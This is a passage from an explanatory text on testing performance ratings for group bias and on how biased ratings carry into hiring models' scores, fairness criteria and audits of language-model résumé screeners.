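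A rating gap isn't better evidence of a real difference just because it recurs every year. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied appraisals in which people of colour got lower ratings than white employees, while women, or at least white women, got higher ratings than men. When managers temporarily lost access to employees' self-evaluations, the gaps stayed the same because managers anchored on the previous years' ratings. Five years of similar ratings may therefore reflect only the first year's judgement.

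### Identical work under different names

An investigator can hold performance constant by writing one employee file and putting different names on copies of it. Each manager receives one version at random and rates it on the company's usual form. Because the work is identical and random assignment spreads strict and lenient managers evenly across the versions, a difference in average ratings too large to be chance must come from the names.

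This method is best known from research on applicants. *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts an experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, about the same benefit as eight more years of experience. Critics asked whether all the employers had noticed the names, and whether the names suggested social class as well as race. The experiment probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics matter, because the paired résumés matched on details such as neighbourhood, which can also signal race.

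Experiments on how people evaluate finished work have had more mixed results. Franzen and Wöhner (2026), in *Is the evaluation of performance gender specific?*, thought a name might be too weak a cue, so they used two-minute videos in which a man or a woman gave the same talk. In one experiment 3,157 students watched AI-made avatars, and in another 2,909 members of the Swiss public watched real presenters. Neither group rated women lower, and the students graded them slightly higher, by 0.10 on a six-point scale. In earlier research that Franzen and Wöhner review, participants guessed that male students had solved more maths problems than female students (16.4 against 15.7). Of five experiments on teaching evaluations, three found higher ratings for men and two found no overall difference. In the online labour market studied in *Expectation vs. reality*, evaluations rose with the worker's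 performance and did not depend on whether the worker's gender matched the stereotype for the job.

One of the earlier experiments suggests that bias is most likely to appear when the quality of work is open to dispute. Researchers posted questions and answers on a large mathematics forum under male and female usernames. New accounts with female names earned fewer points for their questions, but not for their answers, which readers could check. Among accounts with a high reputation, those with female names earned more. A company that tests its managers should therefore include work of disputable quality, because a stereotype has little room to affect the rating of a file full of clear successes.

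Small experiments can easily miss bias. If the name changes the average rating by half a standard deviation, an experiment needs about 63 managers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a change of 0.1 standard deviations, it needs about 1,570 per version, which is more managers than most companies have.

The managers in such an experiment are also judging a stranger on paper. In a real review, the manager has known the employee for months and may have grown closer to some employees than to others. Using a file removes that source of bias, but it may exaggerate the effect of stereotypes, which count for more when a manager knows little about the person. The test shows whether managers treat identical work differently in the experiment, and applying that result to annual reviews requires assuming that they behave the same way there.

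If managers can judge work anonymously, an investigator can hide the names instead of inventing them. In *Gender bias in peer performance evaluations*, Saygin and Knight (2025) did this with essays in a large university course. They randomly assigned each essay to student graders and to official graders who could not see who wrote it, and paid or otherwise rewarded the students for matching the official grade.

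Male students gave classmates without female-sounding names higher scores for content but lower scores for writing style. Female students showed neither bias. A single overall score could have hidden the men's biases, because they ran in opposite directions.

### Comparison with output

If sales figures or work tests show the same gap as the ratings, the ratings may be accurate. But an output measure can have systematic error too, so subtracting one gap from the other gives

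rating gap − output gap = error gap in ratings − error gap in output

The comparison isolates rating bias only if the output measure is unbiased and covers the same parts of the job.

Psychologists who think that average rating bias is small have good evidence of this kind. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) compared objective measures and subjective ratings of the same Black and white employees in 53 samples, and found almost identical gaps. Roth and colleagues found that objective measures often showed the larger gap, whereas Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002) found the opposite. The table gives these results as McKay and McDaniel report them, alongside their own. Positive numbers mean that white workers scored higher.

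| Meta-analysis | Type of performance | Gap in ratings | Gap in objective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman | All types | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw | All types | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Roth and colleagues | Quantity of work | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Roth and colleagues | Quality of work | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Roth and colleagues | Job knowledge | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Roth and colleagues | Absenteeism | 0.13 | 0.23 |
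| McKay and McDaniel | All types | 0.28 | 0.22 |

If most of the rating gap came from prejudice, it should be much smaller when a machine or a test measures performance. In most of these rows, it isn't much smaller. But some rows are based on little data, such as the objective figure for quantity of work, which comes from three samples.

The result also depends on which measure of performance the ratings are compared with. In McKay and McDaniel's data, the gap was 0.53 on tests of job knowledge, 0.09 for attendance and −0.06 for accidents. The gap in overall performance ratings was 0.35, so the ratings appear to favor Black workers when compared with knowledge tests but to disadvantage them when compared with attendance. The gap was generally larger for measures that correlate more strongly with cognitive test scores. McKay and McDaniel suggest that group differences in those scores may be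 one cause of the performance gap, and list rating bias and unequal opportunity as other possible causes. They call their discussion of causes largely speculative.

Noise also makes *d* smaller by spreading out individual scores, and ratings are usually noisier than counts. McKay and McDaniel assumed a reliability of 0.6 for ratings on multi-item scales and 0.8 for objective measures, with lower values for single items. After they corrected for unreliability, the gap was 0.40 in ratings and 0.27 in objective measures, and the difference between the two grew from 0.06 to 0.13. If the objective measures were unbiased and covered the same work, 0.13 would be an estimate of average rating bias.

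Both conditions are doubtful, because employers and customers influence output. A police officer's arrest record depends partly on where the officer patrols. McKay and McDaniel included studies in which Black and white officers worked in areas with different crime rates, while Roth and colleagues excluded them. Suppose a company gives B salespeople poorer territories, which lowers their sales by half a standard deviation, and their managers also lower their ratings by half a standard deviation. The two gaps match, so the investigator clears the managers of bias, although both records understate the B workers' performance. Prejudiced customers could produce the same result. Managers can also lower the output itself, as they did with the French cashiers, so even an accurate count may reflect their influence.

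Investigators often compare the ratings of A and B workers who have the same output. The thesis *Differential Prediction* (2008) argues that this approach is more useful than two common alternatives, provided that the analysis includes the race of both the rater and the worker and the interaction between them. It can still find bias where there is none. Suppose that managers are fair, B workers really do perform 0.5 lower on average, and the sales record has a reliability of 0.8. A B worker with high sales is then more likely than an A worker with the same sales to have had a lucky year. At equal sales, the B workers' true performance is lower by

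(1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1

Fair managers who notice this will appear to take 0.1 off B workers' ratings. An investigator can reduce the problem by averaging sales over several periods or by using a statistical model that accounts for the noise.

### The same workers under managers of different groups

When an A manager and a B manager rate the same workers, the performance gap is the same for both and drops out:

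gap from A managers − gap from B managers = error gap of A managers − error gap of B managers

Comparing white and Black raters is a better test of bias when both rate the same workers. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, combined 74 studies of white raters with 14 of Black raters. According to the figures McKay and McDaniel quote, white raters rated white workers higher by a *d* of 0.37, and Black raters rated Black workers higher by 0.45. The two sets of raters were largely judging different people, so real differences in performance, as well as favouritism, could have contributed to these gaps.

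Sackett and DuBois (1991) removed that explanation by using workers rated by both a Black and a white rater. Mracek (2011) summarises their results in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*. Both groups of raters gave white workers higher ratings on average, although the gap was larger among white raters. The two groups' ratings of white workers differed by no more than 0.003 of a standard deviation, while white raters rated Black workers 0.02 to 0.10 of a standard deviation lower than Black raters did.

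These differences are small, and Sackett and DuBois did not think they proved bias, because nobody knew the workers' true performance. Stauffer and Buckley (2005), in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, reviewed the same research and said it is a mistake to believe that supervisors' ratings are free of racial bias. They argued that if Black and white supervisors disagree systematically about the same Black workers, at least one group must be wrong. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't establish whether white supervisors rate Black workers too low or Black supervisors rate them too high.

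Stauffer and Buckley also consider the effect large enough to matter in practice. If a company trains a hiring model on a label that marks anyone rated more than one standard deviation above average as a top performer, a deduction of 0.10 standard deviations reduces the share of a group with that label from 15.9% to 13.6%, a loss of about one in seven. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, the loss is about one in five.

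The comparison can also miss much larger biases, because any error that both groups of managers share cancels out. If the managers who mark B workers down were equally common among A and B managers in the worked company, the difference would be zero, although the error gap is 0.5. The comparison covers only workers with both kinds of rater. *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers* (1997) had ratings from more than 20,000 bosses, but far fewer managers had ratings from both a Black and a white boss, peer and subordinate. People in such mixed workplaces may not be typical.

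Mracek compared ratings with hands-on tests of technical knowledge and proficiency to check which raters were wrong. By this standard, majority-group supervisors overrated minority workers and peers overrated them more, while ratings of majority workers were accurate. This counts against the idea that white supervisors generally deflate Black workers' ratings. But a test measures what someone can do on the day, and ratings may also reflect effort and conduct over months, so some of the apparent overrating could be credit for work the test did not cover.

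Kordsmeyer and colleagues compared ratings from male and female managers, who mostly rated different employees. On a three-point scale of potential, men's average was 0.15 higher than women's under male managers and 0.09 higher under female managers. For performance, the difference was about 0.01 on a four-point scale under both. Part of the company-wide performance gap arose because male managers rated everyone more generously and men were more likely to work for them.

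Most companies have few employees with two supervisors, but many who have changed managers. If B workers' ratings fall by a point when they join a particular manager's team, and A workers' ratings don't, the fall can't come from a fixed difference in ability. It could still come from a change in performance, as with the French cashiers, so the investigator needs output records from before and after the move.

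### Whether the form works the same way for both groups

Most rating forms have several items, such as quality of work, speed, teamwork and leadership. A common statistical model treats each as

item rating = baseline + slope × performance + noise

The form has measurement invariance if the baseline and slope of every item are the same for both groups. To test a single item, an investigator can match A and B workers on the other items and see whether B workers still score lower on that one. If managers take a point off B workers only on leadership, B workers will score lower on leadership than the A workers they are matched with.

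The test works only if at least some items are unbiased. If managers take a point off every item for one group, the model counts the whole deduction as lower performance, and the test finds no bias. An item can also stand out for a legitimate reason. Pulakos and colleagues studied 8,642 soldiers in *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings* (1989). According to McKay and McDaniel, white soldiers got higher ratings for technical skill and discipline, and Black soldiers for military bearing. Such a pattern might come from stereotypes or from real differences in the soldiers' strengths. An investigator can use it to choose which items to check against examples of actual work.

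Another test compares how closely ratings follow measured performance in each group. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined correlations from 25 studies and found that supervisors' ratings were more strongly related to measured work performance for Black workers than for white workers. Supervisors evidently did distinguish between better and worse Black workers. But subtracting the same amount from every rating in a group doesn't change the correlation. In the worked company, the correlation between ratings and true performance is 1 for A and 0.89 for B, because only some managers mark B workers down. If all managers did so, the bias would be twice as large, but the correlation would be 1 for both groups and this test would not detect it.

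The choice of outcome can also weaken such tests. Kordsmeyer and colleagues found that ratings predicted promotion about equally well for men and women. Because the company used the ratings in deciding promotions, this is evidence that it applied them consistently, but it doesn't show whether they were accurate.

### Comparing graders who scored the same candidates

Developers of automated interview tools can have several people score the same recordings and see how the scores depend on the grader. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues did this in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (2022), using 100 interviews from Aspiring Minds, an assessment company that employed two of the five authors. They recruited 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India; the Indian participants had experience in human resources. Each participant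 read, heard or watched three randomly chosen interviews, rated how likely they would be to hire each candidate, and answered questionnaires about their own attitudes and thinking style. The published analysis covers the audio and video versions.

Interviews were randomly assigned to graders, so systematic differences between types of grader must come from the graders. In both the United States and India, graders who trusted their feelings more gave higher ratings, as did those who looked for the best option rather than settling for a good enough one. More patriotic graders in the United States gave lower ratings, as did graders in India who expressed more support for women's rights. A developer who hired different graders would have trained the model on different labels for the same candidates.

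A consistent difference between graders is evidence of systematic error, but not necessarily of group bias, because a strict grader may be equally strict with everyone. *Gender Gap in Performance Evaluation* (2025), a study of seminar presentations at a Czech university, found that female students were less likely than male students to give the top grade, but found no sign that students of either gender favoured men or their own gender. To find group bias, an investigator has to check whether the difference between graders depends on the candidate's group. Teodorescu and colleagues found in India that the effect of graders' belief in their own cultural superiority depended on the candidate's gender, but they did not find this in the United States.

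Their claim that the machine corrects human biases is less convincing. They subtracted the human score from the machine's score and found that several traits that raised human scores lowered the difference. But a candidate's machine score is the same whoever the human grader is, so anything that raises the human score must lower the difference. The result would be the same if the machine's scores were random numbers.

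The study also had no record of how the candidates later performed, so it can't show which graders were right. Teodorescu and colleagues propose using the graders with the lowest scores on the traits in question as a standard for the rest. That assumes these graders are accurate, which would need testing. Choosing graders by agreement has a similar weakness. When Aspiring Minds prepared its original training data, it removed raters whose scores differed too much from the others'. This makes the labels more reliable, but if most raters share a prejudice, it may remove the ones who don't.

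An employer can use this design by asking all its managers to score the same set of work samples, with names from both groups assigned at random. The scores would show which managers are strict with everyone and whether managers as a whole score one group lower for the same work. A few samples per manager are not enough to identify bias in any one manager.

### What different results allow an investigator to conclude

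Suppose the example company's analysts send the same file to managers in the teams with low B ratings, under either an A name or a B name. If these managers take off a full point for a B name, and their ratings of one file otherwise vary by about a point, 16 managers per version would give a good chance of detecting the difference. A clearly lower average for the B name would establish that they judge identical work differently, but not how much they take off in real reviews.

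The records of B workers who transferred into these teams can help with that. If their ratings fell while their output held steady on comparable tasks, the fall is probably rating error, and its size is an estimate of the bias. If ratings and output both fell, the new manager or the new tasks may have made their work worse, and raising the ratings would not fix the cause. If B workers keep their low ratings after leaving these teams, their performance may be weak, or their new managers may be copying the old ratings. The company can check for copying by asking for ratings from managers who haven't seen the old ones.

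When A and B managers disagree about the same B workers, at least one group of managers is wrong. Blind scoring of actual work, or a hands-on test that covers the job well, can help determine which. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the managers may share a prejudice.

An output gap as large as the rating gap is evidence that the ratings are accurate, but only if the groups had comparable tasks, customers and managers. In that case, the investigator can treat most of the gap as a real difference in performance and look for its causes, including those the company is responsible for. Otherwise, the matching gaps don't show whether the ratings are biased.

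If none of the tests finds bias, the investigator should report how large a bias the tests could have missed. A names experiment with 200 managers per version has a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations. Even an estimate of zero would be consistent with a bias large enough to explain two fifths of a half-point gap.

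## How rating bias passes into a model's scores

Suppose the example company's tests show that some managers take a point off B workers' ratings. The effect on applicants then depends on where the ratings enter the hiring model. The model may pass on only part of the error, or it may lower the scores of people no biased manager has rated.

### Ratings as the target

The company trains a model to predict ratings from résumés and group membership. A résumé partly indicates how well a person will perform, but not which manager they will get. When an A worker and a B worker have equally good résumés, the B worker's rating is 0.5 lower on average, so the model that predicts ratings best will score B applicants 0.5 lower than comparable A applicants. The inputs don't show which B applicants would have had a biased manager, so the model subtracts the average loss from all of them.

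Deleting group membership from the data solves this only if nothing else on the résumé is related to it. Suppose 80% of B workers and 20% of A workers list an item that has no bearing on performance, such as a particular college. Since the groups are the same size, B workers make up 80% of the people with the item and 20% of the people without it. The average error in their ratings is

with the item: 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4

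without the item: 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1

The model therefore scores people with the item 0.3 lower than equally qualified people without it. Averaged over each group, the error in the scores is

B: 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.34

A: 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.16

A gap of 0.18 remains, a little over a third of the original. Some of the harm has also shifted to A applicants with the item, who now lose 0.4 each, while B applicants without it lose only 0.1 each.

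Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a general result with the same structure. It applies when the error in the labels depends on a person's group but not on the rest of the application:

gap passed on = gap in label error × how far the inputs separate the groups

In the example, only the item gives information about group membership. The probability of belonging to B, given the item, averages 0.68 for B workers and 0.32 for A workers, so the gap is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.18. With three unrelated items of this kind, the gap would be 0.33.

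Real applications contain many more clues. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. They raised the men's scores, lowered the women's, and trained models on the altered scores. The inputs were mainly text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. Given one man and one woman at random, a model using these numbers could pick out the man 99.6% of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, it was still right 81.3% of the time. When they switched only those signs in the original text from female to male, the estimated probability that the applicant was a man rose by 0.91, so nearly all of the added bias would reach the model's scores. With the largest bias (an average of 2.5 points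 up for men and 2.5 down for women), the top fifth of applicants included almost no women. Most employers are likely to have far less bias than that, but the share that passes through does not depend on the size of the bias. *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (2025) likewise found that removing a sensitive variable changed algorithms' predictions little if closely correlated variables remained.

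Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known case of a model using such clues. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) recounts that the tool was built on a decade of the company's résumé data and learned to penalise the word "women's" and downgrade graduates of two all-women colleges. Isley and colleagues point out that this penalty, usually blamed on biased hiring records, could also arise from accurate labels if the model lacks job-relevant information that differs between men and women. Signs of gender then stand in for the missing information. In their data, a model trained on the unaltered scores favoured applications with female signs by about 0.64 points, although the margin of error was wide. The bias almost disappeared when they added better information about the applicants. A penalty on a group's typical résumé items is therefore a reason to check the ratings, but it doesn't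 prove that they are biased.

Bias also passes into the scores when the company gives a vendor only a list of its top performers. In the example, B workers make up 36% of that list instead of half. A classifier trained on these examples will treat traits common among B workers as less typical of good employees.

### Past ratings as an input

For internal moves, the company might have a sound target, such as a well-designed work test that candidates take after a year in the new job, and use past ratings only as an input. If the model gives the past rating a weight of 0.5, a worker whose manager took off 1 point loses 0.5. (A weight of about a half is realistic. It is roughly what a single rating deserves as evidence of performance if half of its variance is noise.)

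Here unfair ratings lower the scores of only the B workers who received them, not those with fair managers, so the average gap between the groups is 0.25. The sound target also limits the damage, because a model gives less weight to ratings that predict that target badly.

If group membership is also an input, the model can learn from the sound target that B workers do better than their ratings suggest. The best single adjustment is to add 0.25 to every B worker's score, which closes the gap between the group averages. But every B worker's score is then off by 0.25, too low for those whose managers marked them down and too high for those with fair managers.

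The result is worse if the target is next year's rating from the same manager. The old markdown then helps predict the new one, so training the model doesn't correct for it. In the noise-free example, where each worker's performance stays the same, last year's rating predicts this year's perfectly, so it gets a weight of 1 and the worker's score drops by the full point. If the company then uses the model to fill a post under a fair manager, the worker's score still includes the old manager's error.

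### Why a biased model looks accurate

Developers normally compare several versions of a model and keep the one that predicts best. Suppose the company tries three: one that is unbiased, one that uses the résumé item, and one that uses group membership directly. All three use the same information about qualifications, which correlates at 0.5 with true performance. Applicants resemble the current workforce, and the company hires the top 10%.

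| Version of the model | Score gap | A applicants hired | B applicants hired | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Uses the résumé item | 0.18 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Uses group membership | 0.5 | 17.4% | 2.6% | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The company can measure each version's correlation with ratings but not with true performance. It will therefore choose the most biased version, which is the worst at predicting performance. Testing the model on employees left out of the training data doesn't help, because the same managers rated them. A larger sample doesn't help either, because it only makes the company more certain of the wrong ranking.

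The hiring rates also show that the same half-point gap has a larger effect in the model's scores than in the ratings. When the company compared ratings directly, 15.9% of A workers and 9.1% of B workers counted as top performers. The model that uses group membership hires nearly seven A applicants for every B applicant. A model with imperfect information gives scores that are closer together than the ratings, but the bias stays the same size. The unbiased scores in this example have a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a half-point gap is a whole standard deviation.

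Isley and colleagues found the same reversal in the admissions data. Models with access to the text embeddings predicted the altered scores better than a model restricted to 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. The restricted model was the most accurate at predicting the original scores. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had added the bias themselves and kept the original scores.

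Psychologists call this kind of problem criterion contamination, meaning that the measure being predicted contains something it shouldn't. It can make a model's predictions look better than they are. Oltmanns (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, criticises studies in which a language model reads people's answers to a depression assessment and predicts their scores on that same assessment. Such studies often report nearly perfect predictions, but much of this success could come from the overlap between the answers and the scores. A hiring model that uses past ratings to predict later ratings by the same managers has a similar advantage.

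### When one group's ratings are noisier

Noise can also change who gets hired if one group's ratings are noisier than the other's. Suppose every manager is fair, group A's ratings are accurate, and managers see so little of group B's work that the noise in their impressions is as large as the real spread in performance.

If managers record their impressions unadjusted, B's ratings spread out, and 24% of B workers get a rating above 1, compared with 15.9% of A workers. But cautious managers move uncertain impressions towards the average, as Golman and Bhatia's Alice did. They would halve each one, and only 7.9% of B workers would get above 1. Both groups have the same average rating in either case, but a list of top performers could contain far too many B workers or far too few, depending on how managers deal with uncertainty.

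Noisy ratings cause a different error when a model uses them as an input. If managers record raw impressions, a B worker rated 1 has an expected performance of 0.5, while an A worker rated 1 performs at 1. A model that gives the rating the same weight in both groups will overestimate B workers with high ratings and underestimate those with low ones. Comparing average scores would not reveal this, because the errors cancel.

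### People with no outcome and ratings of new hires

An employer has no performance ratings for people it turned down, so it may find out that its model overestimated someone it hired, but not that the model underestimated someone it rejected. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, call this censored feedback, and consider errors against qualified members of a disadvantaged group among the hardest to correct because of it.

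The ratings of the people hired can also make the model look fair. The version that uses group membership turns away many B applicants who are better than the A workers it hires. Because B applicants have to be better to reach its cutoff, the B workers it hires have an average true performance of 1.16, compared with 0.74 for the A workers. Under the same managers as before, half of these B workers lose a point from their ratings, so their average rating is 0.66, against 0.74 for the A workers. An analyst who compares the new hires' ratings will see a gap of only 0.08 and may conclude that the model treats the groups alike.

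Retraining on these ratings doesn't correct the model. A regression compares people with similar qualifications, and among equally qualified new hires, B workers still get ratings 0.5 lower, so the model learns the same penalty again. The penalty would grow if managers saw the model's scores and let them influence their ratings, because each new set of labels would then contain the previous model's error as well as the managers' own.

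### Which fairness criteria withstand faulty records

Developers often require a model to satisfy a fairness criterion, a rule that some statistic must be equal across groups. Liao and Naghizadeh asked which of these criteria still hold when a firm chooses its model on biased data and applies it to people whose data are correct. They studied yes-or-no decisions based on a cutoff, and four criteria:

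- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates.
- True positive rate parity requires the firm to accept the same share of qualified people from each group.
- False positive rate parity requires it to accept the same share of unqualified people from each group.
- Equalised odds requires both of the last two.

The worked company shows why errors in the labels affect these criteria differently. Suppose a model accepts 60% of the true top performers in each group and 10% of everyone else, so that it meets all four criteria. For A, the records are correct. For B, they miss about 680 of the 1,587 top performers among 10,000 workers. If those omissions are random, the model accepts 60% of the B workers who are on the list, and the true positive rates still match. But the 9,093 B workers recorded as ordinary include the 680 who aren't, and the model accepts 60% of those. The measured false positive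 rate for B is therefore

(0.1 × 8,413 + 0.6 × 680) / 9,093 = 13.7%

The rate for A is 10%. A company that requires equal false positive rates would therefore raise the threshold for B workers, making a fair model unfair. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, because it only requires counting how many people the model selects, not knowing who is qualified.

Liao and Naghizadeh prove this pattern in general. If past decision-makers overlook qualified members of the disadvantaged group at a constant rate, demographic parity and true positive rate parity still hold, but false positive rate parity does not. If they instead rate unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, demographic parity and false positive rate parity still hold, but true positive rate parity generally does not.

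Errors in the features do more damage. If the data understate the disadvantaged group's features, none of the criteria is guaranteed to hold, including demographic parity. True positive rate parity still holds if the features of qualified people are correct, and false positive rate parity still holds if those of unqualified people are. This result applies to firms that set their cutoffs on faulty data and then measure new applicants accurately. If new applicants' features contained the same error as the training data, selection rates would stay equal, because the firm would have set its cutoffs using the scores it will see.

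Liao and Naghizadeh tested the theory on credit scores, income data and German loan records, not on hiring data. They treated the credit data as correct and lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a fairness criterion, the most profitable rule soon excluded all Black borrowers. Demographic parity and true positive rate parity held, but the difference in false positive rates rose from below 0.01 to about 0.04. In the income and loan data, models trained on biased labels with a fairness criterion were sometimes more accurate on correct data than models trained without one. The unbiased model in the table above is also more accurate on correct data.

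A fairness criterion can hold despite biased labels and still not protect the firm or the applicants from error. When labels overlooked qualified people in one group, demographic parity and true positive rate parity both raised the cutoffs for everyone, so the firm accepted too few people from either group. The theory also assumes that qualified people are overlooked at the same rate whatever their features. This is only approximately true in the example company, because a manager who takes a point off B workers' ratings removes those slightly above the cutoff from the list of top performers and leaves the most outstanding. The B workers who remain are somewhat better than typical B top performers, so a model will recognise them more easily, and their acceptance rate will overstate how well it recognises those who were removed.

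### When noisy decisions let a model undo bias

A model trained on biased decisions can still choose better than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) sets out a theoretical model in which a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for a single interview. One type is stronger, but the recruiter is biased towards the other. Mood or other chance influences sometimes lead the recruiter to interview the stronger candidate anyway. An engineer then trains an algorithm on a record of who passed the interview, in which candidates who never got one count as failures. The algorithm always picks the type with the better record.

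Suppose stronger candidates pass 60% of their interviews and weaker ones pass 30%. The outcome depends on how often the recruiter's inconsistency leads to the right choice.

| Recruiter interviews the stronger candidate | Recorded successes, stronger type | Recorded successes, weaker type | Algorithm's choice | Pass rate under recruiter | Pass rate under algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 15% | 22.5% | Weaker type | 37.5% | 30% |
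| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Stronger type | 42% | 60% |

The switch comes at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third. Above this threshold, the recruiter's lapses act as an accidental experiment showing how good the stronger candidates are. Below it, the algorithm reproduces the bias and removes the lapses that let some stronger candidates through, which makes hiring worse. Even above the threshold, the data understate the stronger type's advantage unless the recruiter chooses completely at random. Cowgill also shows that a model fits past decisions best when recruiters are biased and consistent, which is when it has the least chance of improving on them, so a developer who looks for a good fit will tend to avoid the data from which a model could learn the most.

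*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict who would receive a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 new applications and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically received an interview, and the company's human screeners decided whether to interview the rest. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

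The most informative candidates are those the algorithm picked and the screeners would have rejected. They passed their interviews 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than candidates both had chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, but they don't come from a manager's opinion, and the company did not reward people for producing more of them. The algorithm also selected more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. These results are strong evidence that a model trained on human decisions can improve on those decisions.

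The evidence that noise was the reason is weaker. Cowgill states that the gains came from candidates whom recruiters had treated inconsistently, but in the 2020 draft the sections on noise and on differences between candidates contain only headings.

For an employer with biased ratings, the target matters more. The algorithm learned from job offers, which depended on interviews with other employees, so the résumé screeners' bias could keep people out of the interview but couldn't lower their marks in it. Biased ratings are a different problem, which Cowgill's 2019 paper covers in an extension. If evaluators discount the stronger type's successes, the recruiter has to choose that type more often before the algorithm will. With a large enough discount, no amount of inconsistency helps. When the pass rates are 60% and 30%, that point comes when evaluators ignore half of the stronger type's successes:

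largest discount that noise can overcome = (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5

In the worked company the two groups perform equally well, so the same formula gives a limit of zero. Even if recruiters had picked A and B workers at random, any discount in B's ratings would lead the algorithm to prefer A. Inconsistent hiring supplies the missing outcomes of people whom recruiters would normally reject, but it can't repair the outcomes once managers have recorded them wrongly. (The theory treats evaluations as biased but free of noise, so it doesn't say what noisy ratings would add.)

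Cowgill's broader argument still holds. The alternative to a biased model is often a biased person, so an employer should compare the two instead of holding the model to a standard that nobody meets. But human screeners in the experiment agreed with the algorithm 85% of the time when they knew it had chosen the candidate, compared with 60% when they judged independently. If managers defer to a model's scores in the same way, their ratings of new hires will no longer be an independent check on the model.

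### Language models checked against human judgement

Screening résumés with a general-purpose language model removes one way for managers' bias to enter the scores, but someone still has to judge the model's choices. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that earlier studies compared those choices with human ratings or with the people an employer had hired. Both are poor standards because a model that shares the recruiters' prejudices will agree with their decisions more often.

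They instead constructed pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design. They started from 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then made a second version by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, the best of the nine models tested chose the better candidate about 99% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% to 93% of cases and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini was right in only 50% to 59%. In most errors, the model refused to choose rather than choosing the worse candidate. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

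Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in signs of race and gender. The right answer was to choose neither, but most models picked one in more than 10% of cases. When they had to choose, several favoured women and Black candidates, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Comparing the models' choices with recruiters' choices would not have shown whether these preferences were errors, because recruiters might have had their own preferences.

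These tests show whether a model recognises the qualifications in a job description, so they can prove that a screener is bad. A good result doesn't prove that the screener can identify good employees, because the tests don't measure whether people with those qualifications do the job better. Employers usually use performance ratings to measure that.

Consistency is no substitute for that evidence. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested models on the résumés of 102 invented candidates, rewritten in different styles without changing the facts. The most accurate of the small open models tested ranked the better candidate higher 78% of the time, but the result changed in 30% of its comparisons when only the presentation was different. For two simple keyword-matching programs, the result changed in only 4% to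 5% of comparisons, but they ranked the better candidate higher less than half the time. They were stable partly because the test kept many of the key phrases in every version.

Some developers now replace the human judges with other language models. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) uses several models to decide which résumés are good, and three of them classified 39% of the résumés differently. The developers consider this a realistic imitation of how recruiters disagree. But matching these judges only shows that a screener agrees with other models, which may have learned the same prejudices from similar text.

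A benchmark can mislead even when the right answers are known. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. A language model wrote the 300 test CVs and made them longer for stronger candidates. Sorting them by length alone scored 0.994 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 0.9997 for the trained tool. When the researchers made all the CVs about the same length, the tool still worked well, but counting how often a CV mentioned the publication venues named in the job advertisement now separated strong candidates from weak ones almost as well.

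The tool's designers did not train it on past hiring outcomes because they expected those to be biased. Instead, it learns from each committee's judgements of a few CVs and discards what it has learned when the session ends, so old prejudices can't accumulate in the model. But the committee's judgements are also ratings, and if its members undervalue one group's CVs, the tool can learn to rank similar CVs lower.

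## Matching score distributions across groups

Matching the groups' score distributions requires only the scores and each person's group, so an employer whose ratings run low for one group can do it without finding out which managers are responsible. The employer can apply matching to the ratings before training a model, to the model's inputs, or to its output scores, and this choice affects how much error remains.

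### Percentiles and standard scores

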